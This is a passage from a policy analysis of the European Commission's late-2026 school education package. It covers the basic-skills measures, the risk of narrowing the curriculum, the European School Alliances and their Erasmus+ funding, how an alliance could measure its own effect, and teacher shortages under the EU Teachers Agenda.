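The 2025 action plan contained a pilot scheme that sounded more ambitious, offering pupils early, individual help. It was to become a main part of the package, under the name Basic Skills Support Scheme. A summary of the Commission's 2026 work programme from the Austrian Parliament lists "European School Alliances and Basic Skills Support Scheme" as one of the package's two components, due in the third quarter of the year. As late as March 2026, a European Union brochure described a "dedicated support scheme to strengthen basic skills" as forthcoming.

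By July the Commission had dropped the scheme's name, and its call for evidence referred to acceleration measures instead. The basic-skills measures it announced in November are the recommendation, the School Alliances and the advisory network, which have most likely taken over the scheme's functions. Member states would pay for early help and tutoring if they follow the recommendation, while the network and the regional services would provide advice.

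A support scheme suggests a defined service for pupils, which was lost when the proposal became a network for schools and their advisers. A pilot would have shown whether early individual help works in European schools at a known cost. A nine-year-old who cannot read well would now depend on the school receiving good advice, rather than getting a place with a tutor.

### Whether the focus narrows the curriculum

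ETUCE, the teachers' union federation, objects that a focus on basic skills narrows the curriculum. School hours are fixed, so a school under pressure to raise scores in some subjects will tend to take time from others.

This happened in the United States under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, which required states to test pupils every year in reading and mathematics and act against schools that fell short. Thomas Dee, Brian Jacob and Nathaniel Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, found that the law led schools to move time from science and social studies to reading, but did not change the total time they gave to core academic subjects.

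The European Commission can answer that its definition of basic skills is much wider than the American one, since its 2025 action plan counts digital skills and citizenship alongside the three PISA subjects. The Commission named all five again when it opened its call for evidence, and von der Leyen listed them all in the statement that CDE Almería published. The list covers both subjects that American schools cut back, science and social studies, so a school that dropped civics to make room for reading drills would be neglecting a basic skill.

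The definition helps only if all five skills get similar priority, and at present they do not. ACA, a Brussels association that follows EU education policy, lists "Literacy, mathematics and science for all" as ministers' first priority for 2026 to 2030, with digital skills and citizenship under a separate heading. The excellence targets leave out both, and civic knowledge has no target of any kind. On launch day, The Brussels Times shortened the package's first priority to "improving literacy, maths and science". Governments that want to show progress by 2030 will look first at the three subjects that PISA tests.

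The list also contains nothing to support art, music, history, foreign languages or sport. Pupils from well-off families can get some of these outside school. Poorer pupils are more likely to need extra help with reading and to miss other lessons to get it.

The reply therefore weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. The stronger defence of the proposal, which the Commission has less reason to advertise, is that the recommendation is not binding. American schools cut science and social studies under threat of sanctions, and a Council Recommendation carries no sanctions. The danger would come from a national government that responded with its own high-stakes tests. Ministers could guard against this by asking one another, in the final text, to protect teaching time for other subjects.

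It would be in their own interest to agree, because reading seems to depend on knowing about the world. David Grissmer and colleagues (2023) studied children who applied by lottery for places at nine Colorado schools with a curriculum rich in history, geography, science and the arts. Those who won a place later scored considerably higher in reading than those who lost. The schools differed from their neighbours in other ways too, so the curriculum may not explain the whole difference. But if it explains even part of it, a school that cuts history to make time for reading practice may end up with weaker readers.

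## European School Alliances and the Erasmus+ money behind them

Schools and local authorities can apply to form a European School Alliance themselves, whereas governments will decide whether to follow the recommendation on basic skills. An alliance is a long-term partnership of schools and school authorities from several member states, with a measurable plan to improve pupils' results in at least one basic skill. Erasmus+ will support the alliances from 2027. A school that struggles to teach mathematics could learn from one abroad that teaches it well, but it is hard to say how often that happens, or how an alliance would know that its pupils had learned more.

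### How an alliance would work

The 2027 Erasmus+ programme guide, which sets out what the programme will fund, has no chapter on School Alliances. The contents page of its Spanish edition, the European Commission's *Erasmus+ Guía del Programa* (2026), lists eight pages on European Partnerships for School Development. The European School Education Platform's *Erasmus+ 2026 call for proposals published* describes this type of project as new in 2026.

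These partnerships are very probably the pilot alliances. In its factsheet on the 2025 action plan, the European Commission promised to pilot the first alliances through Erasmus+ in 2026, and the partnerships appeared that year with the same kinds of members. Their rules are the best available guide to how an alliance would work, though the Commission could still change them.

A school authority must lead each partnership, according to *European Partnerships for School Development* (2025), an Erasmus+ brochure for applicants. The lead authority brings at least two schools from its own country, and at least one partner authority abroad brings two more. There is no upper limit on a partnership's size. General schools from early childhood education to upper secondary can take part, as can teachers' associations, parents' associations and pedagogical institutes. Members may come from the 27 EU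 countries or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia and Türkiye.

Putting authorities in charge is sensible because a municipality or school board can release staff for training, cover their lessons and introduce a new method across its schools, while a head teacher who learns a better way to teach fractions abroad can change only one school. But the rule also shuts out keen schools whose authorities are not interested, and those authorities may well be the ones with the weakest schools.

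Applicants have less freedom than in an ordinary Erasmus+ project. A briefing for Dutch-speaking applicants, *Informatiesessie KA240-SCH Europese partnerschappen voor de ontwikkeling van scholen* (2026), explains that the objectives, budget and three-year length are all fixed. Applicants choose their tasks from a set list and must include a plan for long-term impact. Three years is short for something the Commission calls long-term, so long-term impact will depend largely on whether the authorities keep working together after the grant ends.

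The tasks fall into two groups. The first concerns teaching. Staff design and test new lessons, teach together, mentor one another, and work out how to replace colleagues who are away. The second aims to make cross-border work routine. For example, partners might reserve weeks in the school year for time abroad, or agree to count what a pupil learned there. Six of the ten areas of cooperation listed by Erasmus+ belong to this second group. That balance suits a project whose stated objective is to make European cooperation a standard part of school education, but an alliance meant to raise results in reading or mathematics would need most of the areas to concern teaching.

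The November package adds the improvement plan. The Commission's announcement requires only that progress in a basic skill be measurable. It doesn't specify the test, the starting point or the size of the improvement. A useful plan would need all three, along with a deadline and a list of the classes involved. For instance, two cities might agree to give all their 13-year-olds the same mathematics test every May and to cut the share who fail by five percentage points within three years. Their teachers could then write lessons on the topics pupils most often get wrong, and watch one another teach them.

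Methods for teaching mathematics and science are easier to share between countries than methods for teaching reading. A lesson on speed works much the same in Portuguese and Polish, whereas a method for teaching six-year-olds to read depends on how regular their language's spelling is. Portuguese and Polish schools could still exchange ideas on how to get teenagers through longer texts, where scores have fallen most.

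Partnerships of this type receive a lump sum, which the EU pays under the *Handbook on the lump sum funding model* if the members carry out the project as agreed. If the School Alliances keep this system, an alliance that holds every planned workshop will get its full grant even if its pupils' scores fall. Paying by results would probably be worse, since it would tempt schools to choose an easy test or leave weak pupils out of it. But under lump sums, the word "measurable" will matter only if someone outside the alliance checks the measurements.

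### From promise to first projects

Members of the European Parliament debated the idea of European School Alliances on 13 March 2025, eight days after the Commission published its action plan. Christophe Hansen, the agriculture commissioner, explained the idea to them. According to Agence Europe's *To complete European education area, MEPs debate a future 'Schools Alliance'*, he described better cooperation and mobility between schools as "a catalyst" for teaching and learning basic skills. In that account, mobility comes first and is expected to lead to better results, whereas the November 2026 version starts from the results.

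Applications for the first partnerships closed on 9 April 2026, and the first 50 were due to start on 1 October. The Commission presented the package five weeks later, too soon to have learned anything from them about pupils' results. It hopes to be supporting 100 alliances a year by the time these pilot partnerships finish in autumn 2029, nearly two years into the next long-term budget.

The alliances were modelled on the European Universities initiative, according to *Commission's "skills first strategy" unveiled* (2025), an article from SwissCore, Switzerland's research and education office in Brussels. The initiative started in 2019 with 17 alliances and has grown to 65, which link about 570 institutions. The table lists it alongside the school partnerships and eTwinning, the EU's online network for joint school projects.

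| | eTwinning | European Partnerships for School Development | European Universities alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | Two teachers | Two school authorities and four schools, from two countries | Three universities, from three countries |
| EU grant | None | €400,000 over three years | Up to €14.4 million over four years |
| Scale | More than a million teachers have registered since 2005 | 50 in the first round | 65 alliances |
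| Main aim | Joint projects between classes | Better teaching and routine cross-border learning | Joint degrees and exchanges of students and staff |

A university alliance can receive about 27 times as much a year as a school partnership. Universities can also do more with a partner, because they design their own courses and award their own degrees, and their students are adults who can spend a semester abroad and often study in English. A primary school follows a national curriculum, and its pupils are too young for a semester abroad. The university alliances have been popular, but they weren't set up to raise students' marks, so their growth is not evidence that schools could raise test scores by forming alliances.

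eTwinning is closer to ordinary school life. Two teachers meet on the platform and run a project between their classes, which might swap letters or compare weather records. It costs almost nothing and needs no permission from a ministry. In September 2026 the platform's editors presented a book of projects on all five basic skills. The European School Education Platform's *Building basic skills through eTwinning* (2026) argues that these skills "aren't a checklist to be covered" and that pupils develop them through real tasks and collaboration. Many teachers would agree, but an alliance with a measurable plan will need some kind of checklist. The two approaches could still work together, with eTwinning as a cheap way for schools to find out whether they get on before they apply for a grant.

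### What the 2027 call pays for

The 2027 Erasmus+ call opened on 18 November 2026 with a budget of over €5.3 billion. According to the European Commission's *La Comisión abre la convocatoria Erasmus+ 2027* (2026), it is the first call to fund the package's priorities. The budget has grown by only about 2% from the 2026 call's €5.2 billion or so, while Switzerland and the United Kingdom are joining the programme. The Commission expects the call to support 1.6 million participants and more than 120,000 organisations, from universities to sports clubs.

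Schools are guaranteed a fairly small share of Erasmus+ money. The current programme's law reserves 83% of the budget for education and training, and at least 15.2% of that for school education. For the 2027 call, that minimum would be about €670 million. Much of the schools' money pays for travel. The European Commission's *Mobility for pupils and staff in school education* describes grants for pupil exchanges, for teachers to shadow colleagues or take courses abroad, and for visiting experts.

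A school that wants to work with partners on a shared problem can apply for several kinds of grant. In recent calls, small-scale partnerships have been worth €30,000 or €60,000, and ordinary cooperation partnerships up to €400,000. Applications for both open on 17 December 2026, with deadlines in February and March 2027, according to the Europe Region of World Physiotherapy's *Erasmus+ 2027 Call for Proposals Is Out* (2026). School development partnerships had an April deadline in 2026. If the 2027 deadline is similar, an authority that first heard of alliances in November has about five months to find a partner abroad, agree on a skill and write an application. Authorities that already have foreign partners will find this much easier.

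Under the 2026 terms, a partnership of the minimum size has about €22,000 a year per member. In much of western Europe, that would not pay for a half-time teacher. It could cover several staff visits, a shared test and some lesson cover, but not daily tutoring, which has the best record of raising scores. An alliance can help teachers teach better on this budget, but national funds would have to pay for the extra teaching time.

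Erasmus+ also funds policy experimentations, which are better suited to finding out what works. In these projects, public authorities in several countries try out a measure together and evaluate it. The 2026 call document, *European policy experimentations* (2025), published by EACEA, the EU agency that manages the programme's larger grants, has a separate topic on proficiency in basic skills at school. An earlier project, MENTEP, ran a randomised trial in eleven countries of an online tool that teachers use to rate their own digital skills. The trial measured teachers rather than pupils, but it showed that schools in many countries can take part in the same experiment with Erasmus+ money.

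### A hundred alliances a year

In July 2025 the Commission proposed spending €40.8 billion on Erasmus+ from 2028 to 2034, compared with about €26 billion from 2021 to 2027. Inflation will offset part of the increase, and the new programme would also absorb the European Solidarity Corps, the EU's volunteering scheme. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the programme is meant to offer a common space for good, inclusive education across borders. That aim is broad enough to include School Alliances, but it doesn't guarantee them funding. The proposal also drops the minimum share for each sector, so schools would have to compete with universities for money that the law now reserves for schools.

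None of these amounts is final, because all 27 governments must agree on the long-term budget and the European Parliament must approve it. National leaders were aiming for a deal by the end of 2026, but they had not reached one when the Commission presented the package. Germany's government rejected the overall size of the budget on the day the Commission proposed it. This uncertainty is presumably why the Commission called its figure of 100 alliances a year an ambition.

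The Commission could afford 100 new alliances even if governments cut the proposed Erasmus+ budget by a third. At €400,000 each, the alliances would cost €40 million a year, or €280 million over the seven years, which is about 0.7% of the proposed budget.

The alliances' low cost also shows how little they could change by themselves. EU governments spent about €800 billion on education in 2023, most of it on schools. The alliances would add about five cents a year for every €1,000 of that total. If the Commission started 100 new alliances every year until 2034 and each had the minimum of four schools, they would reach 2,800 schools, out of well over 150,000 in the EU. With ten schools in each alliance, they would reach 7,000, still less than one in twenty.

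So the alliances could affect results across the EU only if other schools copied them. The Commission seems to expect this, since it gives school authorities the leading role and asks applicants to plan for impact beyond the project. But authorities would be wise to copy only what has worked, and earlier European projects have left them little evidence of what works.

### What earlier school cooperation achieved

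Evaluations of European school projects are mostly favourable, and most rely on participants' own reports. Friedhelm Maiworm, Heiko Kastner and Hartmut Wenzmann (2010) studied school partnerships under Comenius, the EU programme that Erasmus+ replaced in 2014. Teachers reported that pupils had become more interested in other countries and improved their language and social skills. In *Study of the impact of eTwinning on participating pupils, teachers and schools* (2013), the consultancy Education for Change used case studies and found benefits mainly for pupils' motivation and teamwork. In *eTwinning Ten Years On* (2015), Caroline Kearney and Àgueda Gras-Velázquez surveyed about 6,000 teachers, most of whom said the eTwinning network had improved their teaching.

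These studies did not measure test scores. They also relied on teachers who had chosen to take part and had often put a good deal of unpaid work into their projects. They are likely to be more enthusiastic than their colleagues, and their pupils might have been keener anyway. The reported benefits are believable and worth having, especially in languages and citizenship, but they are not a reason to expect better results in mathematics.

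In September 2026 the Commission gave its European Innovative Teaching Award to 112 Erasmus+ projects that taught basic skills, 28 of them in school education, according to The Brussels Times' *EU links skill-building education awards to urgent deficit in basic literacy* (2026). It chose them with the national agencies that run the programme. The winners may well include methods that raise scores, and an alliance looking for something to try could reasonably start with them. But the award doesn't show which methods work, because that requires comparing their pupils' test results with those of other pupils.

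One exchange outside Erasmus+ did have such a test. From 2014 the English government sent primary teachers to Shanghai, where pupils had come top in PISA mathematics, and brought Shanghai teachers to teach in England. Mark Boylan and colleagues (2019), in *Longitudinal evaluation of the Mathematics Teacher Exchange*, followed the 48 schools in the first round and compared their results with those of similar schools. Most of the schools changed how they taught. The study found some evidence of better results at age 7, but none of a general improvement at age 11. Of the exchanges that have been evaluated, this is about the closest to a School Alliance in mathematics, and England's schools had the advantage of a strong partner and a government keen to spread the method.

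Trials of teachers working together within one country have had mixed results. Richard Murphy and colleagues (2017) tested Lesson Study, in which teachers plan a lesson together, watch one of the group teach it and then revise it. Lesson Study is very similar to the collaborative teaching on the Erasmus+ list. Their trial in 181 English primary schools found no gain in reading or mathematics.

A simpler arrangement had more success in Tennessee. *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (John Papay and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which schools paired a weaker teacher with a colleague who was strong in the skills the first one lacked. The weaker teachers' pupils scored 0.12 SD higher than pupils in comparison classes. The pairs worked in the same building and knew exactly what they were trying to improve. An alliance could give its teachers equally clear goals by choosing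 partners for what they do well, instead of starting with schools that already know each other. But it cannot put them in the same building, and two teachers who live 1,500 kilometres apart and share only a second language will have fewer useful conversations.

### Whether an alliance could tell that it had worked

Suppose an alliance of six schools tests 100 pupils at each school in mathematics before the project begins. Of these 600 pupils, 204 underachieve, or 34%, which is almost exactly the EU average. Three years later the schools test another 600 pupils of the same age, and 174 underachieve, or 29%. The alliance would report that it had cut underachievement by five percentage points.

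It could not be sure of that. Each year group is a small sample, and one will contain more strong pupils than another by luck. The usual formula for the standard error of the difference between two such shares is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 600 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 600) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. Researchers normally allow about twice that in either direction, which makes a margin of just over 5 points. The true change could lie anywhere between no improvement at all and a fall of about 10 points. Put differently, if the alliance's work really did cut underachievement by five points, a comparison of this kind would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it.

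The real margin is wider, because pupils in the same school share teachers and classmates. A good mathematics teacher may leave, or a new housing estate may bring in different families. If such changes typically move each school's rate by five points from one year to the next, the margin for the six schools grows to nearly 8 points.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead however many pupils they include. Schools tend to join an improvement project after a bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. National trends also affect the results. The EU's underachievement rate in mathematics rose by 4.4 points between 2022 and 2025, so an alliance that held its rate steady over those years would have done well, but its before-and-after figures would have shown no improvement.

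Cutting underachievement by five percentage points is an ambitious target. It requires a gain of about 0.14 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of 0.06 in large British and American trials. An average programme would cut underachievement by about two points, which a single alliance could never distinguish from chance.

Many alliances together could, because with 100 alliances of this size, and an equal number of similar schools outside the scheme taking the same tests, the margin would fall to about 1.1 points, even allowing for yearly swings in individual schools' results. Even the first 50 partnerships could have had a margin of about 1.5 points if their members had all taught and tested the same subject. The choice of comparison schools would matter a lot, since authorities that apply for European projects are probably better organised than those that do not. As with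 the 30 regional services, the fairest solution would be a lottery among the good applicants, with the Commission following both the winners and the losers.

Pooling the results would require some uniformity, because each alliance may choose among five basic skills and its pupils may be 6 or 15. If the alliances divided equally among the five skills, the margin for each skill would rise to about 2.4 points, larger than the effect of an average programme. Citizenship would be the hardest to compare, because few countries test it regularly. The Commission could let alliances choose freely but ask each one to give a short common test in mathematics or reading, and to report average scores as well as the share of pupils below the minimum. Averages use information from every pupil, so they detect smaller changes. The tests would have to take place before the first alliances start work in 2027,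 to record the pupils' starting level.

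## Teacher shortages and the EU Teachers Agenda

Tutoring, coaching and School Alliances all need experienced teachers, and most EU countries are short of them. The Commission's response is the EU Teachers Agenda, the second of the two texts that ministers will vote on. It covers careers, working conditions, training and teachers' say over AI. It cannot set pay, although some of the best evidence on retaining teachers comes from studies of pay.

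### How to count missing teachers

A school system has a teacher shortage when it cannot fill its posts with people qualified for them at the pay and conditions it offers. Heads who cannot find a physics teacher may hire someone unqualified, ask a biology teacher to take the lessons, merge two groups or drop the subject, but few leave a class without an adult. Ministries differ in which of these responses they count, so two countries with the same shortage can report very different figures.

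France recruits most of its teachers through competitive exams, and its education ministry reports how many posts are still empty afterwards. The Dutch ministry also asks in its surveys about "hidden" vacancies, which schools cover with unqualified staff or by rearranging classes. Skolverket, Sweden's national agency for education, counts teachers who lack a licence and a qualification in any subject they teach. In *Out-of-field teaching in post-primary mathematics education* (2009), Máire Ní Ríordáin and Ailish Hannigan looked for teachers in Ireland who were working outside their own subject. As part of PISA, the OECD asks head teachers whether a lack of staff is holding back teaching.

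| Place | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | Posts still empty after the 2022 recruitment exams | More than 4,000 |
| Netherlands | Open and hidden vacancies in primary schools, 2023 | Just under 10% of posts |
| Sweden | Compulsory-school teachers without a licence and subject qualification | About three in ten |
| Ireland | Mathematics teachers with no qualification to teach mathematics, 2009 | 48% |
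| OECD average | Pupils whose head teacher reported a lack of teaching staff, 2022 | 47% |

Most of the Irish teachers in the table were fully qualified in other subjects, such as science or business, so a count of vacancies would not have included their posts. Ireland then paid for a part-time diploma in mathematics teaching, and a later survey found that about a quarter of mathematics teachers lacked a qualification in the subject. Retraining can evidently reduce this kind of shortage considerably.

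Head teachers' reports of shortages call for more caution. The OECD average rose from 26% in 2018 to 47% in 2022, and the French figure rose from 17% to 67%. French schools did not lose teachers on anything like that scale in those four years. Heads were probably also reacting to absences during the pandemic and to more news coverage of shortages.

Forecasts vary even more. Germany's education ministers expected a shortage of about 14,000 teachers in 2030. In 2022, the education researcher Klaus Klemm, working for a teachers' union, put it at 81,000, mainly because he expected far fewer people to qualify. For Portugal, Luís Catela Nunes and colleagues (2021) estimated that schools would have to recruit about 34,500 new teachers by the 2030/31 school year, largely to replace those who retire.

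Shortages also differ by subject and place. The European Commission wrote in July that they were worst in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), in vocational training and in disadvantaged regions. Eurydice, the EU's network for information on education systems, found in *Teachers in Europe* (2021) that 35 European systems had a shortage, and that many of these also had surpluses in other subjects or areas. A general recruitment campaign would do little for a country that has no physics teachers in its villages but plenty of history teachers in its capital.

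The Commission plans to track progress partly through a "teacher dashboard" in its annual Education and Training Monitor. If governments agreed to count vacancies, unqualified staff and out-of-field teaching in the same way, the dashboard could show whether the Agenda was helping. Standardising these counts would cost little, and the EU is well placed to do it.

### Why schools are short of teachers

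Age is the most predictable cause of the shortages. Cuomo (2026) reported in *EU teaching staff is ageing* that four in ten EU teachers are 50 or over, and that in Italy more than half are. The EU has roughly five million school teachers, so about two million will reach retirement over the next 15 years or so, an average of some 130,000 a year. Falling birth rates will offset part of this. About 3.7 million babies were born in the EU in 2023, compared with 4.7 million in 2008, and primary schools in many regions will soon need fewer teachers. Secondary schools will need fewer teachers only later, and the fall in births will not increase the supply of physics teachers.

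In TALIS 2024, the latest round of the OECD's international survey of teachers, about one in five teachers under 30 said they intended to leave teaching within five years. Not all of them will leave, and some who do will return. *Teacher attrition the first five years* (Lindqvist, Nordänger and Carlsson, 2014) followed 87 Swedish teachers from graduation and found that many departures were temporary. Schools still have to replace teachers who leave for a few years.

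Too few people complete teacher training. The Stifterverband, a German foundation that supports higher education, calculated that about 52,500 people a year started teaching degrees in Germany, but only about 28,300 finished the practical training that follows. Some of the others chose a different career, but many were already at university and interested in teaching, so keeping them may be easier than recruiting other students.

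Workload and stress come up in nearly every survey. The Commission said teachers commonly leave because of heavy workloads and long hours, and noted that they spend only about half their working time teaching. ETUCE (2026), citing the EU's workplace safety agency, reported that almost half of lower secondary teachers in Europe experience stress at work and 24% say the job harms their mental health. In the same research, nearly 80% of educational establishments named difficult pupils and parents as a major risk.

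Teachers' pay varies so much between countries that an EU average would not be very informative. Italy came last in the Commission's 2026 comparison for both education spending and how far teachers' pay rises during their careers (Bonini, *Istruzione, l'UE 'boccia' l'Italia*, 2026). Vocational schools also have to compete with industry for teachers, because an electrician or a software developer can usually earn more there. Speakers at an event held by the EU's vocational training agency described low salaries, high turnover and limited career progression (Cedefop, *Summary note*, 2025).

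Teachers also feel that the public has little respect for them. In TALIS 2024, only about 4% of French lower secondary teachers thought society valued their profession. The European Commission's *Investing in education 2026* (2026) describes teachers as confident that their work matters but unsure "whether society still sees and appreciates them".

Yet 76.5% of teachers would choose the job again, according to the same report's analysis of TALIS data (Italian Network, *LAVORO*, 2026). Teachers who were satisfied with their pay, worked in supportive schools or collaborated with colleagues were more likely to say so, while those under stress were less likely. These are correlations, and the 2024 survey covered only working teachers, so it doesn't show why others had already resigned.

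### What the Agenda asks governments to do

According to EUbusiness, the proposal asks member states to tackle shortages by making teaching careers and working conditions attractive, strengthening initial training and professional development, and giving teachers agency in the use of AI. Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν*, an article for HuffPost Greece, that Mînzatu demanded respect and better working conditions for teachers at the launch, adding "let's wake up".

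The request on careers addresses the problem that in many countries a good teacher who wants promotion has to become a head and stop teaching. A ministry could create posts for teachers who mentor new colleagues or lead a subject across several schools, and give them fewer lessons to teach. It would then have to pay someone else to teach the lessons they give up, and a country short of teachers will struggle to spare its best ones from the classroom.

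The Commission has two concerns about initial teacher training. Enrolment and graduation do not keep pace with schools' need for teachers, and new teachers feel better prepared to teach their subject than to handle multilingual classes, pupils' emotional development or racism. Longer courses might prepare teachers better but also put off applicants, especially people in their thirties who are leaving another career.

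Grants for trainees are a fairly well-tested way to raise enrolment. England pays bursaries that differ by subject and change from year to year, and *The impact of training bursaries on teacher recruitment and retention* (Dawson McLean, Sarah Tang and Jack Worth, 2023) uses this variation to estimate their effect. Each extra £1,000 raised the number of trainees in a subject by about 3%, and the people it attracted were no more likely than others to leave teaching later. Ministers could recommend bursaries without addressing teachers' pay, because bursaries go to students rather than employees.

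The request on AI builds on conclusions that ministers approved on 11 May 2026. Delegations from all the member states had agreed in April on the text, the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The ministers want AI to support teachers' autonomy rather than replace it, and they asked governments to include AI literacy in teacher training, according to *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers* (2026), an article by EPR, a network of disability service providers.

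"Agency" here could mean that each teacher decides whether to use a chatbot to plan a lesson, which most can already do, or that teachers help choose the systems their school or ministry buys. ETUCE wants the second, and its European director, Jelmer Evers, has asked for teachers to have a role in governing EDU-EDIC, the new consortium for shared digital services. The final recommendation will matter more if ministers state which decisions teachers should share in and at what stage, because consulting teachers after a ministry has signed a contract would give them very little agency.

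### Why the EU cannot set pay

The Agenda's planned legal basis includes Article 153 of the treaty, but Article 153(5) says the article does not apply to pay, the right of association, strikes or lock-outs. EU governments wanted wages to remain a matter for national governments, employers and unions.

In November 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained how far this exclusion goes when it ruled on Denmark's challenge to the minimum wage directive. The Court upheld most of the directive because EU law may affect pay indirectly, for instance by encouraging collective bargaining. It struck down a list of criteria governments had to use when setting minimum wages, and a rule that stopped some of those wages from falling, because both interfered directly with how countries set pay. An EU law fixing a minimum salary for teachers would clearly be unlawful for the same reason.

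A recommendation is different because it is not binding. Ministers could probably write that teachers' salaries should be competitive with those of other graduates, as long as they left the amounts to each country. They may not want to, since unions would cite it against them in the next round of wage talks.

The cost explains their caution. Staff pay makes up around 60% of public spending on education, so a 10% rise for all education staff would cost EU governments about €50 billion a year, more than nine times the Erasmus+ budget for 2027. Education's share of public spending fell from 10% in 2019 to 9.7% in 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU education spending stabilises, but continuous support for teachers remains essential* (2026). Returning to the 2019 share would add about €25 billion a year, enough to fund half of that pay rise.

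Binding EU laws on working conditions have already changed teachers' careers. Italy used to employ many teachers on one temporary contract after another while they waited for recruitment competitions that had no fixed date. In the *Mascolo* case of 2014, the EU Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law on fixed-term work, a ruling it could not have based on a recommendation. Partly in response, the Italian government planned to give permanent posts to about 100,000 teachers in its 2015 school reform.

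A new law on stress at work might have similar force. On 2 September 2026 the European Parliament's employment committee asked the Commission to propose legislation on psychosocial risks, meaning workload, harassment and other threats to mental health at work. Such a law could oblige school employers to assess and reduce these risks, whereas under the Teachers Agenda they would only be asked to do so.

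### What keeps teachers in post

The best European evidence on how pay affects teacher retention comes from northern Norway. Between 1993 and 2003, teachers at schools with a history of vacancies earned about 10% more than colleagues elsewhere. Schools gained and lost this premium over time, so Torberg Falch's *Teacher Mobility Responses to Wage Changes* (2011) could compare each school with and without it. The premium cut teachers' probability of resigning by about six percentage points.

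England has tried extra payments for teachers of particular subjects. Sam Sims and Asma Benhenda (2022), in *The effect of financial incentives on the retention of shortage-subject teachers*, compared young mathematics and physics teachers who were eligible for the payments with similar teachers who were not. The payments were worth about 8% of salary, and eligible teachers were 23% less likely to leave state schools while the payments lasted. In North Carolina, Charles Clotfelter and colleagues (2008) studied a bonus of $1,800 a year for mathematics, science and special education teachers in schools with many poor or low-scoring pupils. The bonus reduced turnover by about 17%.

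Small payments may have no effect. Corinne Prost (2013) found that a modest bonus for working in French priority education zones did not reduce turnover. Together, these studies support substantial payments to teachers who are hard to replace, which would cost far less than a pay rise for all teachers. Unions often dislike higher pay for physics teachers than for history teachers, and the studies cannot show how history teachers would react over a longer period.

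Career rules can also give teachers a reason to stay. France uses a points system to decide which teachers can transfer to popular regions. The government offered extra points to teachers who spent at least five years in certain disadvantaged schools. Benhenda and Julien Grenet (2020) found in *Stay a Little Longer?* that teachers then stayed longer in those schools. The scheme cost little, but it works only in countries where the state assigns teachers to schools and many teachers want to move.

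The largest trial of mentoring for new teachers found that it had no effect on how many stayed, though it did help their pupils. Steven Glazerman and colleagues (2010), in *Impacts of Comprehensive Teacher Induction*, randomly assigned 418 American primary schools, with 1,009 new teachers, either to an intensive programme with trained full-time mentors or to the usual support. Where teachers had two years of the programme, their pupils scored 0.11 SD higher in reading and 0.20 SD higher in mathematics in the third year. Richard Ingersoll and Michael Strong's (2011) review of 15 studies was more positive about mentoring's effect on retention, but most of those studies were not randomised, and schools that provide good mentoring are probably better places to work in other ways.

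Leadership has a stronger link with retention, though no comparable trial has tested it. In *School Organizational Contexts, Teacher Turnover, and Student Achievement*, Matthew Kraft, William Marinell and Darrick Shen-Wei Yee (2016) followed 278 New York middle schools over five years. When teachers' ratings of their school's leadership rose from average to well above average, turnover fell by about 11%. The study compared each school with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences such as location. But heads may get better ratings because fewer staff are leaving.

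Good evidence on workload is scarce. Surveys link heavy workloads to stress and plans to leave, but few governments have cut teachers' hours in a way that lets researchers measure the result. The Agenda could help by encouraging several countries to try different reductions, for example in administrative work, and compare how many teachers stay.

The Commission can recommend better careers, mentoring and school leadership, and it can pay for some training. Targeted pay rises have the clearest effect on resignations, but only national governments can fund them. ETUCE's *New European Commission report confirms* (2026) argues that competitive salaries alone are not enough and that workload, stress and public esteem matter equally. The survey evidence supports the claim that salaries alone are not enough, but it cannot show that all four factors matter equally. A ministry with a limited budget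 would do well to start with targeted pay rises, where the evidence is strongest.

### From the first Teacher Academies to the second

The EU itself contributes to teacher training through the Teacher Academies, which are partnerships of universities, training colleges and schools from several countries. Erasmus+ has funded them since 2022. The Commission selected 11 in the first round and 16 in the second, exceeding its goal of 25 by 2025. Each could receive up to €1.5 million over three years.

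Each academy had its own theme, on which it designed courses, exchanged trainees and serving teachers, and produced teaching materials. EduSTA, led by JAMK University of Applied Sciences in Finland, developed digital badges that teachers could earn for skills in teaching sustainability. This work was useful but had little to do with shortages. A partnership of universities also has no control over a new teacher's timetable or whether the school offers a permanent contract.

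From 2027, Teacher Academies 2.0 will concentrate on novice teachers and school leaders. This is a good change because novices are at high risk of leaving and school leaders shape everyone else's working conditions. An academy could link the two groups by training school leaders to support their new staff. The American trial suggests that courses and mentors for novices will improve teaching more than retention, so training school leaders may be more valuable.

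The academies' small scale will limit what they can do. If 27 academies each trained 500 new teachers a year, they would reach 13,500, about a tenth of the number needed to replace retiring teachers. Most new teachers will still depend on whatever support their own country provides. The Commission could learn more from the academies by following participants for five years and comparing them with applicants who did not get a place.

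### A seat for unions and employers

The proposal also encourages member states to invite teachers' representatives and the European social partners in education to the High-Level Group on Education and Training, where senior officials from national education ministries discuss priorities for European cooperation. The social partners are ETUCE, which represents the unions, and EFEE, the European Federation of Education Employers.

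This is progress for the unions, but it falls well short of what they asked for. According to ETUCE, they told Mînzatu's head of cabinet in April 2026 that they wanted to help design education policy, not just comment on it. At a Commission hearing for unions and employers on 26 June, ETUCE (2026) summed up its position as "nothing about us without us". An invitation is weaker than a right to attend because each government may decide how much it wants to hear from them. Only 18% of European teachers feel they influence the policies that affect their work, and a union seat in a group of officials in Brussels is unlikely to change that for most of them.

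Unions and employers can also act without waiting for ministers. ETUCE and EFEE published a joint report on wellbeing at work in 2025, and the education sector now has a European agreement on the right to disconnect, which protects staff from having to answer messages at all hours. The agreement deals directly with workload and comes from the organisations that negotiate teachers' conditions. National unions and employers must put it into practice themselves.

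Other unions had stressed esteem as well as money. CESI, a European confederation of independent trade unions, proposed public campaigns, national honours and perhaps a European "Teaching Prize". Governments can easily afford these measures, but there is little reason to think a prize would keep an exhausted teacher in the job.

Since the launch, ETUCE has pressed for more influence without rejecting the package. ETUCE (2026) reported that at a seminar in the European Parliament on 18 November, Evers called for investment in the profession and warned against deregulation that could weaken digital protections. Mînzatu, who opened the event, called the Teachers Agenda a key pillar of the package and said that education could not improve unless teachers were empowered and heard. That meets the unions' demand for a voice, at least in principle, but she has no power to offer them anything on salaries.

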